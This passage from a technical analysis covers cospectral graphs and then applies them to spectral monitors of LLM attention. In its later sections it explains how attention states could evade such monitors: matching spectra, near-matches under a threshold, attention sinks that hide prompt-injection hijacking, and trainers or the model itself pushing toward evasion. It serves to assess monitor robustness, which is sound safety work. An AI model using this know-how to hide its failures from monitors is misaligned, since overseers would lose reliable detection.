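For the five-node pair, the squares of the eigenvalues add up to 8 and the cubes to 0, so both graphs have four edges and no triangles. Both also have 32 closed walks of four steps. In the star, all of these walks go back and forth along edges, but in the other graph, eight of them go once around the four-node ring. The spectrum therefore determines the total number of closed walks but not the number of four-node rings. It also doesn't determine the degrees, which are 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 in the star and 2, 2, 2, 2, 0 in the other graph.

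The spectra of other matrices of the same graph preserve different properties. *On Spectral Graph Determination* (Sason, Krupnik and colleagues, 2024) compares several of these matrices. A graph is bipartite if its nodes split into two groups with edges only between the groups. The normalised Laplacian is the Laplacian with each entry divided by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees.

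| Spectrum of | Number of edges | Closed walks of each length | Number of connected pieces | Bipartite or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacency matrix | Fixed | Fixed | Not fixed | Fixed |
| Laplacian | Fixed | Not fixed | Fixed | Not fixed |
| Normalised Laplacian | Not fixed | Not fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

The Laplacian separates the five-node pair, with eigenvalues 0, 1, 1, 1, 5 for the star and 0, 0, 2, 2, 4 for its partner. But other graphs that differ share a Laplacian spectrum. *Enumeration of Cospectral Graphs with Respect to the Average Flow Matrix* (2026) reproduces two such graphs, found by Haemers and Spence, that have different numbers of triangles. Changing the matrix doesn't help with regular graphs, in which every node has the same degree, because two regular graphs that share one of these spectra share them all.

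### Building a partner by switching

In 1982 Godsil and McKay published a recipe that turns many graphs into partners of themselves, with no search over eigenvalues. It has three steps:

1. Choose a set of nodes, even in number, in which every node has the same number of links to others in the set.
2. Check that every node outside the set has links to none, exactly half or all of it.
3. For each outside node with links to half of the set, delete those links and connect it to the other half.

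In a seven-node example, the set contains nodes 1 to 4, and nodes a, b and c are outside it. Neither group has links among its own nodes.

| Outside node | Links before | Links after |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| b | 1, 3 | 2, 4 |
| c | 1, 4 | 2, 3 |

Before the switch, node 1 is the centre of a tree with three arms, each two links long. Afterwards, node 1 has no links, and the other six nodes form a ring in the order a, 3, c, 2, b, 4. Both graphs have the eigenvalues 2, 1, 1, 0, −1, −1 and −2.

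To see why, let $J$ be the 4-by-4 matrix of ones and define

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}J - I$$

This matrix is symmetric and $R^2 = I$, so it is orthogonal. An outside node's links to the set form a column $c$ of zeros and ones. If $c$ contains $s$ ones, each entry of $Rc$ is $s/2$ minus the corresponding entry of $c$. Multiplying by $R$ therefore swaps the zeros and ones when $s = 2$, which is the switch, and leaves $c$ unchanged when $s = 0$ or $s = 4$.

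Let $Q$ act as $R$ on the set and leave the other nodes unchanged. The adjacency matrix of the new graph is $QAQ$. Since $Q$ is its own inverse, this is a change of coordinates, which preserves the eigenvalues. In general, two undirected graphs share a spectrum exactly when some orthogonal matrix turns one adjacency matrix into the other. Switching works because $Q$ keeps every entry a zero or a one, whereas most orthogonal matrices would produce fractions.

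The first step of the recipe ensures that $R$ leaves the links inside the set unchanged. Sason and colleagues omit this step from their statement of the theorem, but without it the spectrum can change. For example, suppose that nodes 1 and 2 are linked, nodes 3 and 4 are not, and an outside node is linked to 1 and 2. The switch then destroys a triangle, so the spectrum must change.

Switching on a set of two nodes only swaps them, so the graph keeps the same structure (*Switching methods of level 2 for the construction of cospectral graphs*, 2024). Switching on a set of four or more nodes usually, but not always, produces a different graph (*Godsil-McKay switching and isomorphism*, 2014).

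Switching also preserves the spectrum of the complement, the graph with edges and non-edges swapped. Each row of $R$ sums to 1, so $Q$ leaves the all-ones matrix unchanged, and the complement's adjacency matrix is the all-ones matrix minus $I$ and $A$. The three-armed tree and the ring therefore share their generalized spectrum, which consists of a graph's spectrum and its complement's. The generalized spectra of the five-node pair differ because the largest eigenvalue of the complement is 3 for the star and 2.56 for the other graph.

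### Every graph with up to 12 nodes

A computer can check every small graph. Brouwer and Spence (2009), in *Cospectral graphs on 12 vertices*, independently computed the polynomial $\det(\lambda I - A)$ for every graph with up to 12 nodes and got the same results. No graph with fewer than five nodes shares its spectrum with a different graph.

| Nodes | Different graphs | Graphs with a partner | Share | Largest family with one spectrum |
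|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34 | 2 | 5.9% | 2 |
| 6 | 156 | 10 | 6.4% | 2 |
| 7 | 1,044 | 110 | 10.5% | 3 |
| 8 | 12,346 | 1,722 | 13.9% | 4 |
| 9 | 274,668 | 51,039 | 18.6% | 10 |
| 10 | 12,005,168 | 2,560,606 | 21.3% | 21 |
| 11 | 1,018,997,864 | 215,331,676 | 21.1% | 46 |
| 12 | 165,091,172,592 | 31,067,572,481 | 18.8% | 128 |

The proportion of graphs that share a spectrum with a different graph peaks at 10 nodes and then starts to fall, because of graphs with a moderate number of edges. Brouwer and Spence saw no fall among graphs with very few or very many edges, where the proportion might have risen between 9 and 12 nodes.

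The 18.8% is the share of graphs that have at least one partner with the same spectrum, and the chance that two random graphs share a spectrum is far smaller. A graph with 12 nodes shares its spectrum with at most 127 others, so the chance that a second graph drawn uniformly from the 165 billion is one of them is below one in a billion. For larger graphs, Koval and Kwan (2023), in *Exponentially Many Graphs Are Determined by Their Spectrum*, sketch an argument that the chance for two random graphs falls exponentially with the number of nodes. Random graphs will practically never share a spectrum, but the existence of partners matters when the second graph is not chosen at random.

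### Trees and sparse graphs

Schwenk proved in 1973 that almost all trees, which are connected graphs without cycles, share their spectrum with a different tree. *Limbs and Cospectral Vertices in Trees* (2018) explains that "almost all" means the proportion of trees with $n$ nodes that have this property approaches 1 as $n$ grows.

Schwenk's proof concerns limbs, the smaller trees that hang from a larger one at a single node. Let $\varphi(G)$ be the polynomial $\det(xI - A)$ of a graph $G$. If a limb $T$ hangs from the rest of the tree $H$, and $v$ is the node where they meet, then the whole tree has the polynomial

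$$\varphi(T)\,\varphi(H-v) + \varphi(T-v)\,\varphi(H) - x\,\varphi(T-v)\,\varphi(H-v)$$

where $-v$ means that we delete the shared node. The limb enters only through $\varphi(T)$ and $\varphi(T-v)$. If two different limbs agree on both polynomials, we can cut off one and attach the other, and the spectrum of the whole tree won't change, whatever the rest looks like. Schwenk found two such limbs with nine nodes each. He also proved that any given limb appears somewhere in almost every large tree, so almost every large tree allows the exchange.

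*Spectral faux trees* (2022) later proved that almost every tree also shares its spectrum with a graph that is not a tree, like the three-armed tree and the ring above. Godsil and McKay also strengthened the earlier result, using an 11-node limb to make the trees' complements share a spectrum too, so adding the complement's spectrum doesn't remove the problem for trees. *Gathering Information about a Graph by Counting Walks from a Single Vertex* (2024) describes this limb.

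Sparse random graphs, like trees, tend to have partners. Suppose each possible edge among $n$ nodes is present independently with the same small probability, and let $\lambda$ now be the average degree. If $\lambda$ is above 1, a sizeable fraction of the nodes belong to one giant component, which has a core of loops with many trees attached. Van de Berg and Van Werde (2026), in *Are sparse graphs typically determined by their spectrum?*, proved that this component has a partner with probability approaching 1, as long as $\lambda$ is sufficiently far below $\frac{1}{8}\ln n + \ln\ln n$. The 8 in this bound is the number of edges in Schwenk's limb. For a fixed $\lambda$ above 1, the number of partners whose complements also have the same spectrum as the component's complement grows exponentially with $n$.

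These are results about very large graphs, and the sizes involved are worth calculating. By Van de Berg and Van Werde's formula, the expected number of copies of a nine-node limb is at most about

$$n\,c_{\lambda}\,\lambda^8e^{-8\lambda}$$

where $c_{\lambda}$ is the giant component's share of the nodes. At an average degree of 1.5 this comes to one copy per 11,000 nodes. A graph built from a few hundred tokens will usually not contain the limb. It may well have a partner for some other reason, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

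Van de Berg and Van Werde suspect that hanging trees are essentially the only cause. They conjecture that the giant component typically has no partner once all its hanging trees are removed. As evidence, they proved that for sufficiently sparse graphs, no switching that involves a bounded number of nodes can turn the remaining core into a different graph.

### Haemers' conjecture

For graphs in general, most of which are dense, experts disagreed for decades about how common shared spectra are likely to be. Schwenk conjectured in 1973 that almost all graphs share their spectrum with a different graph, as almost all trees do. In 2003 van Dam and Haemers thought it more likely that almost all graphs are determined by their spectrum, a statement now known as Haemers' conjecture.

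Haemers and Spence's search through all graphs with up to 11 nodes was part of the reason for the change of mind. Godsil–McKay switching seemed to account for a large fraction of the partners they found, and it provably affects only a vanishing fraction of large graphs. If most collisions come from switching, they should become rare as graphs grow. The falling shares in the census fit this expectation, but two successive decreases are weak evidence for a limit.

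The conjecture is still open. Weisstein, in *Haemers Conjecture*, confirms this in an entry that already covers the related theorem of October 2026. The results from both sides leave nearly everything undecided:

- Koval and Kwan proved that at least $e^{cn}$ graphs with $n$ nodes are determined by their spectrum, where $c = 0.01$ works for large $n$. Earlier bounds grew only like $e^{c\sqrt{n}}$. If 1,000 nodes is large enough, the bound guarantees about 22,000 graphs, out of a total that has almost 148,000 digits.
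- In the other direction, Zhao cites a bound by Haemers and Spence which guarantees a partner for a fraction of roughly $n^4/(12\cdot 2^n)$ of all graphs. For 50 nodes that is about 5 in 10 billion.

Koval and Kwan also explain why their method won't go much further. The known ways of translating a spectrum into facts about a graph yield about $2n$ whole numbers, such as counts of closed walks. Reconstructing most graphs from these numbers would require each one to distinguish an enormous number of possibilities, and it is hard to see how a direct argument could do that.

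A different approach excludes partners of particular kinds. *Almost all graphs have no cospectral mate with fixed level* (2025) shows that, for almost all graphs, no orthogonal matrix whose entries are fractions with a fixed common denominator, like the halves in $R$ above, produces a partner. Zhao extended this to matrices whose largest denominator grows with the graph, but more slowly than $(n/\ln n)^{1/10}$. These results rule out the simple recipes for almost all graphs, including switching with small sets. The conjecture must also cover orthogonal matrices with very large denominators or irrational entries.

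### The theorem for the generalized spectrum

*Almost all graphs are determined by their generalized spectrum* (Xiang, October 2026) proves the version of the conjecture that uses the spectra of both the graph and its complement. If a fair coin toss decides whether each possible edge among $n$ nodes is included, the probability that some different graph matches the resulting graph in both spectra tends to 0 as $n$ grows. Xiang worked on the proof with the AI model Claude Opus 5.5, and a formal version in Lean is public.

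Until then nobody had proved that even a fixed positive fraction of graphs had this property, although Wang and Wang had estimated by random sampling that at least 99% of graphs with 22 to 50 nodes are determined by their generalized spectrum.

The extra spectrum makes the problem easier because it restricts the orthogonal matrices. By a theorem of Johnson and Newman from 1980, two graphs share a generalized spectrum exactly when their adjacency matrices satisfy $B = Q^{\top}AQ$ for an orthogonal $Q$ that leaves the all-ones vector $e$ unchanged. Then $Q^{\top}A^ke = B^ke$ for every $k$, since both sides start from the same vector. Collecting these vectors into the walk matrix

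$$W = [\,e,\ Ae,\ A^2e,\ \ldots,\ A^{n-1}e\,]$$

gives $Q^{\top}W_A = W_B$. For almost all graphs $W_A$ has an inverse. In that case $Q^{\top} = W_BW_A^{-1}$, so for each partner there is only one possible $Q$, and because both walk matrices contain whole numbers, its entries are fractions. Ordinary isospectral graphs give no such guarantee.

Let $\ell$ be the smallest positive whole number for which $\ell Q$ has only whole-number entries. If $\ell = 1$, then $Q$ is a permutation matrix and the two graphs are the same. In the rest of the proof, Xiang therefore has to show that, for almost all graphs, no prime $p$ divides $\ell$.

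Suppose that an odd prime $p$ did divide it. Since $Q$ is orthogonal,

$$(\ell Q)^{\top}(\ell Q) = \ell^2I$$

and every entry on the right is a multiple of $p$. If we keep only remainders after division by $p$, the columns of $\ell Q$ are perpendicular to each other and to themselves. They are also perpendicular to $e$, and $A$ maps the space they span into itself. Xiang calls a smallest space with these properties a local failure at $p$. A partner with $p$ in its denominators always produces a local failure, though most local failures don't come from a partner.

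A local failure of dimension $d$ should have a probability of around $p^{-2d}$. For $p = 3$ and $d = 1$ that is about one in nine, far too common to exclude. But the sum of $1/p^2$ over all primes above some bound becomes tiny as the bound rises, so large primes should cause no trouble even when taken together. Xiang turns this heuristic into a proof by dividing the primes into three ranges:

| Primes | How the proof deals with them |
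|---|---|
| Up to slightly less than $\sqrt{n}$ | Local failures can occur, but denominators built only from these primes stay bounded. A bounded denominator would require certain vectors with very few nonzero entries, which a random graph almost never has. |
| From there to $e^{n^{1/10}}$ | Eigenvectors modulo $p$ are spread out almost evenly, and repeated eigenvalues are rare, so the total probability of a local failure tends to 0. |
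| Above $e^{n^{1/10}}$ | A local failure would typically force the characteristic polynomial of a related random matrix to have a rational factor of low degree, which is very unlikely. |

The prime 2 needs a separate argument, because the analogue of a local failure always occurs there.

The theorem describes a limit as the number of nodes grows, so it doesn't give the probability for 50 or 500 nodes. We also can't infer anything from it about trees or sparse graphs like those on the previous pages, because they make up a vanishing share of all graphs.

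### A matrix that is enough for almost all graphs

An earlier paper by the same mathematician answers a related question from van Dam and Haemers: is there any sensible matrix whose spectrum alone identifies a random graph? Xiang (2026), in *Natural graph spectra*, first defines "sensible". A natural graph matrix is one that we can build from $A$ by a fixed sequence of three operations: adding multiples of matrices, multiplying matrices, and multiplying them entry by entry. The sequence must be the same for every graph of a given size. The Laplacian qualifies, since

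$$L = (A^2\circ I) - A$$

where $\circ$ is the entry-by-entry product. The diagonal of $A^2$ holds the degrees, and multiplying by $I$ removes everything else.

Xiang proved that for each $n$ there is a natural matrix whose spectrum determines almost all graphs with $n$ nodes. Xiang first showed that a suitable spectrum determines every graph for which the three operations, starting from $A$, can produce all $n$-by-$n$ matrices, and then that random graphs almost always meet this condition.

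The result proves only that such a matrix exists, so it does not provide a feature that a monitor could use. Xiang describes the matrix the proof would yield as quite complicated. It may also differ from one $n$ to the next. The open problems Zhao lists include finding an explicit formula, computing it efficiently, and using one formula for all sizes.

### What carries over to attention graphs

A monitor's designer might take comfort from Xiang's theorem, but attention graphs differ from random graphs in ways that matter.

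Some methods simplify an attention matrix by keeping only the strongest links. If each token after the first keeps one link, to the earlier token it attends to most, the result is always a tree when we ignore direction, because every token has a path back to the first and $T$ tokens have only $T - 1$ links. Keeping the links above a high threshold instead gives a sparse graph, often in several pieces. Large graphs of these types usually have partners, whether or not the complement's spectrum must also match. However, Schwenk's theorem concerns typical trees, and trees built from attention are probably not typical, because sinks make them look more like stars.

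Full attention matrices avoid this problem and raise a worse one. Their weights are real numbers, so matrices with the same spectrum again form continuous families, even for three tokens. If the links between the tokens have weights $a$, $b$ and $c$, and we ignore self-attention, the eigenvalues of the symmetric matrix are the solutions of

$$\lambda^3 - (a^2+b^2+c^2)\lambda - 2abc = 0$$

The spectrum depends only on the product of the weights and the sum of their squares. The weights 0.60, 0.30 and 0.30 give the eigenvalues 0.82, −0.22 and −0.60, and the weights 0.50, 0.49 and 0.22 give the same eigenvalues up to rounding. One link is twice as strong as either of the others in the first set, while the two strongest links are almost equal in the second. A continuous curve of weights between these two sets has the same spectrum.

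A weighted graph on $n$ tokens has $n(n-1)/2$ edge weights. The eigenvalues of its adjacency matrix must add up to zero, so fixing the spectrum imposes at most $n-1$ independent conditions. A typical matrix can therefore vary in at least $(n-1)(n-2)/2$ independent directions without changing its spectrum, or 55 for 12 tokens. The census found that 81% of unweighted 12-node graphs share their spectrum with no other graph, but a typical weighted matrix shares its spectrum with infinitely many others. The number of free directions is the same for the Laplacian, because one of its eigenvalues is always zero. Causal attention matrices have even more freedom relative to their number of weights, since only their diagonal entries affect the eigenvalues.

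The theorems also assume exact eigenvalues, whereas a monitor stores them with limited precision. If it stores 50 eigenvalues at 16 bits each, there are at most $2^{800}$ possible readings, or about $10^{241}$, but there are about $10^{304}$ different graphs with 50 nodes. No more than one graph in $10^{63}$ could have a reading to itself. At 32 bits per eigenvalue, graphs outnumber readings from 75 nodes up, and at 64 bits, from 141 nodes up. So even if Haemers' conjecture is true, most of these graphs would share a stored reading with another graph. The counting argument doesn't show that graphs with the same reading are easy to find, or that a model would ever produce them.

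Finally, "almost all" refers to graphs chosen at random. Dense graphs can still share a spectrum, and some strongly regular graphs do. In a strongly regular graph, all nodes have the same degree, any two linked nodes share a fixed number of neighbours, and any two unlinked nodes also share a fixed number. These numbers determine the entire spectrum. Sason and colleagues cite a computer search by McKay and Spence that found 32,548 different strongly regular graphs with 36 nodes and 15 links per node. All of them have the eigenvalue 15 once, 3 fifteen times and −3 twenty times. Because they are regular, their Laplacians also share a spectrum, and so do their complements. They have 43% of all possible edges, which is close to the density of a random graph, so a reviewer can't rule out such a family by checking that a graph is dense. Anyone free to choose the graph doesn't need this kind of search,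 because they can start from a graph that meets the conditions for switching.

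## Judging whether a model could produce a misleading spectrum

Two different activation states with the same spectrum can mislead a monitor in practice only if a real network can reach the misleading state and still do its task there. Something must also push the network into that state, unless it gets there by accident. Each of these conditions needs separate evidence, beyond a mathematical proof that the two states share a spectrum.

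| Claim | What supports it so far |
|---|---|
| A collision exists | Proofs and worked examples |
| A real network can reach it | Constructions in small networks; mostly counting arguments for large language models |
| The network still does its task there | Experiments on small networks that kept their function or their answers while their activations changed shape |
| Something pushes it there | Results on other monitors that use activations, but apparently none on spectral monitors |

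Large dimension counts, such as those for fibres, support only the first claim.

### Counting the room in Llama-3.1-8B

LapEigvals shows how far apart the first two claims can be. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so with $k = 10$ the monitor keeps 10,240 numbers per text. At 100 tokens, each head has 4,753 free directions that preserve its whole diagonal and all its column sums. If every head could move independently, the total would be

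$$1{,}024 \times 4{,}753 = 4{,}867{,}072$$

So about 4.9 million directions leave the monitor's input unchanged. This count is slightly low because it holds all 100 eigenvalues of each head fixed, while the monitor keeps only ten.

However, this figure greatly overestimates what the model can do, because it assumes that every entry in the attention matrices can be set independently. The model computes all the matrices from the same 100 tokens with the same weights. Each token enters as a vector of 4,096 numbers, so even someone who could choose these vectors freely would control only 409,600 numbers. The set of attention matrices the model can produce therefore has at most 409,600 dimensions. Holding 10,240 eigenvalues fixed would typically leave about 399,000 dimensions.

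People who write prompts have even less freedom, because they choose words, not vectors. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows roughly $10^{511}$ texts of 100 tokens. A reading of 10,240 numbers stored at 16 bits each has about $10^{49,000}$ possible values. The possible readings outnumber the texts, so counting can't guarantee that any two texts share one. It could for graphs with many nodes because there were more graphs than stored readings.

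On longer texts, the rank of the score matrix is another limit. A head in this model computes its scores from queries and keys of length 128, so the matrix has rank at most 128. This is no restriction at 100 tokens, where the matrix is only 100 by 100. At 1,000 tokens, a matrix of this rank has at most $128 \times (2{,}000 - 128) = 239{,}616$ degrees of freedom, fewer than half the number of attention weights below the diagonal (499,500).

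The heads also depend on each other. Noël, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model Scale?*, note that the Llama 3 models share keys between heads, with eight sets of keys per layer, which makes the heads' attention patterns correlated. They attribute the failure of one of their probes on Phi-4 Mini (AUROC 0.43) to this correlation. Key sharing can't be the whole explanation, since the same probe reached 0.89 on Llama-3.1-8B, but it does reduce the number of ways the heads can vary separately. Changes in one layer also tend to alter the attention in later layers, where they may become visible.

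### Near-matches are enough

These restrictions make an exact match harder to reach, but a monitor with a threshold doesn't require one. For symmetric matrices $M$ and $E$, Weyl's inequality limits how far a change $E$ can move any eigenvalue:

$$|\lambda_k(M+E) - \lambda_k(M)| \le \lVert E\rVert$$

Here $\lVert E\rVert$ is the largest singular value of $E$, and we list the eigenvalues of both matrices in increasing order.

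*The Devil is in the Spectrum* (2026), a paper on preventing representations from collapsing, shows the main step of the proof, which is that adding a matrix with no negative eigenvalues can't lower any eigenvalue. This holds because $\lambda_k(M)$ is the minimum, over all $k$-dimensional subspaces, of the largest ratio $v^{\top}Mv / v^{\top}v$ in the subspace, and the addition never lowers this ratio for any $v$. Let $\varepsilon = \lVert E\rVert$. The matrix $E + \varepsilon I$ has no negative eigenvalues, so $\lambda_k(M+E) + \varepsilon \ge \lambda_k(M)$. Applying the same argument to $M + E$ and $-E$ gives the other half of the inequality, $\lambda_k(M) + \varepsilon \ge \lambda_k(M+E)$.

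Weyl's inequality requires symmetric matrices. An attention matrix with a causal mask isn't symmetric, but the LapEigvals eigenvalues are the diagonal entries of the Laplacian, so we can apply the inequality to the diagonal matrix that contains them. Suppose every attention weight in a network is within 0.01 of its value in a colliding state. Each diagonal entry of the Laplacian is an average of attention weights minus one attention weight, so it is off by at most 0.02. Each sorted eigenvalue is then also off by at most 0.02, by Weyl's inequality.

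The classifier then computes a weighted sum of the eigenvalues with weights $w_i$. If no eigenvalue moves by more than $\varepsilon$, the sum moves by at most $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. For example, if the absolute weights add up to 20 and a benign run scores 1 below the threshold, any state whose eigenvalues all lie within 0.05 of the benign run's also passes. The passing states therefore fill a thick region around the fibre, and two states in it can differ greatly in where their tokens attend.

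Weyl's inequality also guarantees the defender that if a failure shifts some eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix by 0.3, no change smaller than 0.3 can restore the benign spectrum. In theory, a change as large as the biggest shift is always enough, because one can keep the eigenvectors and alter only the eigenvalues. The minimum change therefore depends on how far apart the spectra of good and bad runs are.

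Existing monitors don't fully separate failures from benign outputs. Binkowski and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.889 on TriviaQA, which means that a random hallucinated answer gets a lower hallucination score than a random correct one about one time in nine. Some failures therefore look benign even without any pressure to evade the monitor.

### Keeping the task intact

A misleading spectrum is of little use if the model stops working. The best evidence that it can keep working is Braun, Grant and Saxe's elephant experiment, in which a small digit-recognition network still predicted the same labels. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a language model and a spectral monitor.

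The behavior an attacker must preserve while matching a spectrum also differs from case to case. The author of a malicious prompt needs one text to have one effect, while someone who trains a model needs it to perform normally on millions of texts. A rough count suggests that matching the spectrum on one text is a far weaker result than matching it across a whole distribution. Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion weights, and matching 10,240 eigenvalues on every text imposes 10,240 conditions per text. These conditions surely aren't independent, since similar texts produce similar attention, but if they were, they would outnumber the weights after about 780,000 texts, even before any requirement on the model's answers. That figure is therefore not a real limit.

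### Pressure from whoever writes the input

Someone who writes a model's input can't change its weights and often can't see the monitor. Their best-known attack is prompt injection, in which text in a user's message or a retrieved document directs the model away from the developer's instructions.

In the 2026 workshop paper *Spectral Guardrails* (not the similarly titled paper on tool calls), Noël claims to prove that a successful injection must collapse the attention graph's algebraic connectivity, also called the Fiedler value $\lambda_2$. If the proof is correct, an injection that evades detection by keeping $\lambda_2$ normal would fail as an attack.

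A standard inequality supports part of this reasoning. Let $S$ be a group of tokens in a text of $n$ tokens, and let $w(S)$ be the total weight of the edges between $S$ and the rest. Then

$$\lambda_2 \le \frac{n\,w(S)}{|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

To derive it, start from the fact that $\lambda_2$ is the smallest value of

$$\frac{\sum_{i<j}W_{ij}(x_i-x_j)^2}{\sum_i x_i^2}$$

over nonzero vectors $x$ whose entries sum to zero. Give each token in $S$ the value $n - |S|$ and every other token the value $-|S|$. Only edges that leave $S$ then contribute to the numerator, which comes to $n^2w(S)$, and the denominator is $n|S|(n-|S|)$.

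Suppose the developer's instructions fill the first 20 of 100 tokens, and the later tokens place an average share $a$ of their attention on those 20. Making the matrix symmetric halves each weight, so $w(S) = 40a$ and the bound is $2.5a$. If the injection cuts $a$ to 0.02, $\lambda_2$ can't exceed 0.05. A monitor would flag the text if its readings on benign text are well above 0.05.

The argument therefore works if three assumptions hold. The injection must deprive the whole opening block of attention, including the marker at the start of the text. The loss must remain visible after averaging over all heads in the layer. And benign texts must have clearly higher connectivity.

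#### Attention sinks undermine the first assumption

The start marker is usually an attention sink, so tokens can ignore the instructions completely and still be connected through the marker. Consider four tokens: the marker, an instruction, a piece of injected text, and the last token, from which the model will predict its next word. Every token after the marker gives it a weight of 0.6. The last token gives another 0.3 either to the instruction or to the injected text:

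| | Marker | Instruction | Injected text | Itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, normal run | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Last token, hijacked run | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The instruction and the injected text each place their remaining weight of 0.4 on themselves. Between the two runs, the last token switches from the developer's instruction to the injected one. The Laplacian's eigenvalues are still 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2 in both runs, because swapping the labels of the two middle tokens turns one graph into the other. The connectivity is therefore 0.3 both times.

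A sink has the same effect in longer texts. If every later token gives the marker at least $c$ of its attention, the graph contains a star whose edges have weight at least $c/2$. That star has connectivity of at least $c/2$, and adding edges can't lower it. A sink can therefore keep connectivity above a minimum without anyone designing it to. *The Devil is in the Spectrum* uses the same reasoning to design a "safety net", a fixed side-path that keeps connectivity above a minimum whatever the attention weights are.

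$\lambda_2$ also has an upper bound. The last token's edges to other tokens add up to at most 0.5, so with 100 tokens $\lambda_2$ can't exceed 0.505. If every later token gives 0.6 of its attention to the sink, $\lambda_2$ must lie between 0.30 and 0.505, however the remaining attention is distributed.

Inequalities about attention matrices can therefore establish Noël's claim only if hijacking a trained model also weakens its links through shared tokens such as the marker. That may be true of many attacks, but it has to be tested empirically.

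#### What experiments on attacks show

There is good evidence that injections shift attention. Hung, Ko and colleagues found in *Attention Tracker* that certain heads shift attention from the original instruction to the injected one. Yang, Peng and colleagues argue in *RAP-ID* that an injection must take attention away from the true system prompt. Tsai, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) report in *The Shape of Vulnerability* that adversarial inputs change the topology of attention maps.

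But a shift in a few heads may barely change the average across heads. If 4 of a layer's 32 heads drop their attention to the instructions from 0.30 to zero and the others don't change, the average falls only to about 0.26. The cut inequality then doesn't guarantee any drop in connectivity.

*Spectral Guardrails* reports detection AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.99 on seven models with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters. On the benchmark where attacks were hardest to recognise by their wording, its detector scored 0.965 and a classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.951. The detector is a logistic regression on several measures from every layer. Noël and colleagues' tool-call paper describes the same type of probe with five measures per layer, or 160 for a 32-layer model.

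These results show that the attacks in the benchmarks are usually detectable from some combination of measures. They are much weaker evidence that a successful attack must cause a collapse in connectivity. If every successful injection caused a collapse and benign texts never did, a threshold on $\lambda_2$ alone would be enough to detect successful injections.

Benign texts sometimes cause a large drop in connectivity too. In *Spectral Archaeology*, Noël (2026) found that harmless English sentences in the passive voice lowered the connectivity of Phi-3 from 0.90 to 0.14. (These values presumably come from a Laplacian with a different scale, since the plain one can't reach 0.90 for texts of more than a few tokens.) A designer who doesn't want to flag such sentences has to lower the threshold, which also lets an attack reduce connectivity further without being flagged.

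Bad context doesn't always change connectivity much, either. In *Catching Contamination Before Generation*, Noël (2025) gave models a short context and a statement that agreed with it or contradicted it. In Phi-3-Mini, contradictions lowered $\lambda_2$ by only 0.009. Noël's preferred measure in that paper, the high-frequency energy ratio, fell from about 0.52 to 0.05 in Llama-3.2-1B, which would separate the two groups perfectly. But the paper also gives the average difference for that model as 0.035, which is hard to reconcile with such a large drop. The contradictions were not injections, so they are only indirect evidence about Noël's claim.

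A small study of a different kind of graph found no clear link between changes in the graph's structure and the success of jailbreak attacks. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) compared 30 pairs of prompts using attribution graphs, which trace how internal features contribute to an output. The correlation between graph change and attack success was 0.21 at one layer depth and −0.12 at the other, neither statistically significant. Only four attacks succeeded, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

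### EigenShield's robustness claims

EigenShield is based on the related idea that attacks have a spectral signature, but it is designed to remove the attack instead of detecting it. Darabi, Naik and colleagues (2025) proposed the method in *EigenShield* for models that process images as well as text, and Darabi, Naik and colleagues (2026) extended it under the same name to text-only models. Because EigenShield uses eigenvectors, it isn't a spectral monitor in the sense used here, and its results can't show that a list of eigenvalues is robust.

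EigenShield finds the directions in which a model's input embeddings vary more than random noise would. It keeps those that have large eigenvalues and pass a stability test. In the 2025 version, this test trains a small generative network on ten splits of the data and checks how consistent its reconstructions are. EigenShield then projects each new input onto the retained directions, which Darabi and colleagues call the causal subspace, and discards the rest.

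Darabi and colleagues' main guarantee is almost true by definition. If the perturbation is perpendicular to the causal subspace and the subspace estimate converges to the true one, projection removes the perturbation in the limit. The guarantee depends on attacks being perpendicular to the directions a model needs, which they describe as typical but don't prove. Another of their theorems has conflicting conditions, since it adopts an earlier assumption that the eigenvalues caused by an attack lie below the noise threshold and then assumes that they exceed it.

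The perpendicularity assumption is questionable because a jailbreak in ordinary words uses the same meanings as any other request, so a filter that preserves meaning should preserve much of the attack. The preference for large eigenvalues is also questionable, because Lampinen, Chan and Hermann found that directions with little variance can be essential to a network's answers.

Darabi and colleagues tested the dependence in simulations where 80% of attacks succeeded without the filter. The middle column, which follows from the geometry, gives the share of a perturbation's length that remains if the perturbation lies at exactly that angle to the subspace.

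| Angle between attack and retained directions | Share that survives projection | Attacks that still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0% | 5% |
| 60° | 50% | 20% |
| 30° | 87% | 45% |

They conclude that the method can't defend against attacks aligned with the retained directions.

The reductions are large on real models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate of standard jailbreaks fell from 55.6% to 4.2%. For three automated attack methods that the paper calls adaptive, it fell from 86–90% to 17–21%. In security research, "adaptive" normally means that the attacker designs the attack around the defence. These three are general methods for finding jailbreaks, and the paper describes no version aimed at the filter, so the results provide little evidence about an attacker who knows the method. The paper also warns that EigenShield may encourage attacks designed to evade it.

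For the image-and-text models, the paper counts an attack as successful when the Perspective API, a classifier of toxic language, flags the output as harmful. A polite answer with dangerous instructions might go unflagged, and a filter that garbled the model's answers could look effective. The paper also reports toxicity on clean inputs, but not whether the answers remained useful.

### Pressure from whoever trains the model

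A trainer can change a model's weights, and so can produce internal states that no prompt could. Models optimised against activation monitors have learned to evade them, but no published result appears to show this for a spectral monitor. I see no strong reason to expect spectral monitors to be exempt, because many internal states give the same spectral reading. It is unknown how much performance a model would lose by learning to evade one.

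Ordinary training may also work against a misleading spectrum, since small weights and robustness to weight noise favoured less arbitrary representations in small networks. A misleading state might therefore need continued pressure to survive further training. This extrapolation is plausible, but nobody seems to have checked it in a large network.

A team can make a model's spectrum misleading without intending to. If it repeatedly discards model versions because they raise too many alarms, it selects for low scores, even if the failures remain and only their spectral traces have disappeared. Unrelated changes can also shift the spectrum, as a different batch size did in work by Liu, Paquette and Sous, so a threshold set on one version may miss failures in the next.

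### Pressure from the model itself

A model's weights don't change while it is running, and it can't set its attention weights directly. It can influence later attention matrices through the text it writes, since each new token becomes part of the input. The author of a prompt has the same kind of influence, but the model can usually choose only the later part of the text.

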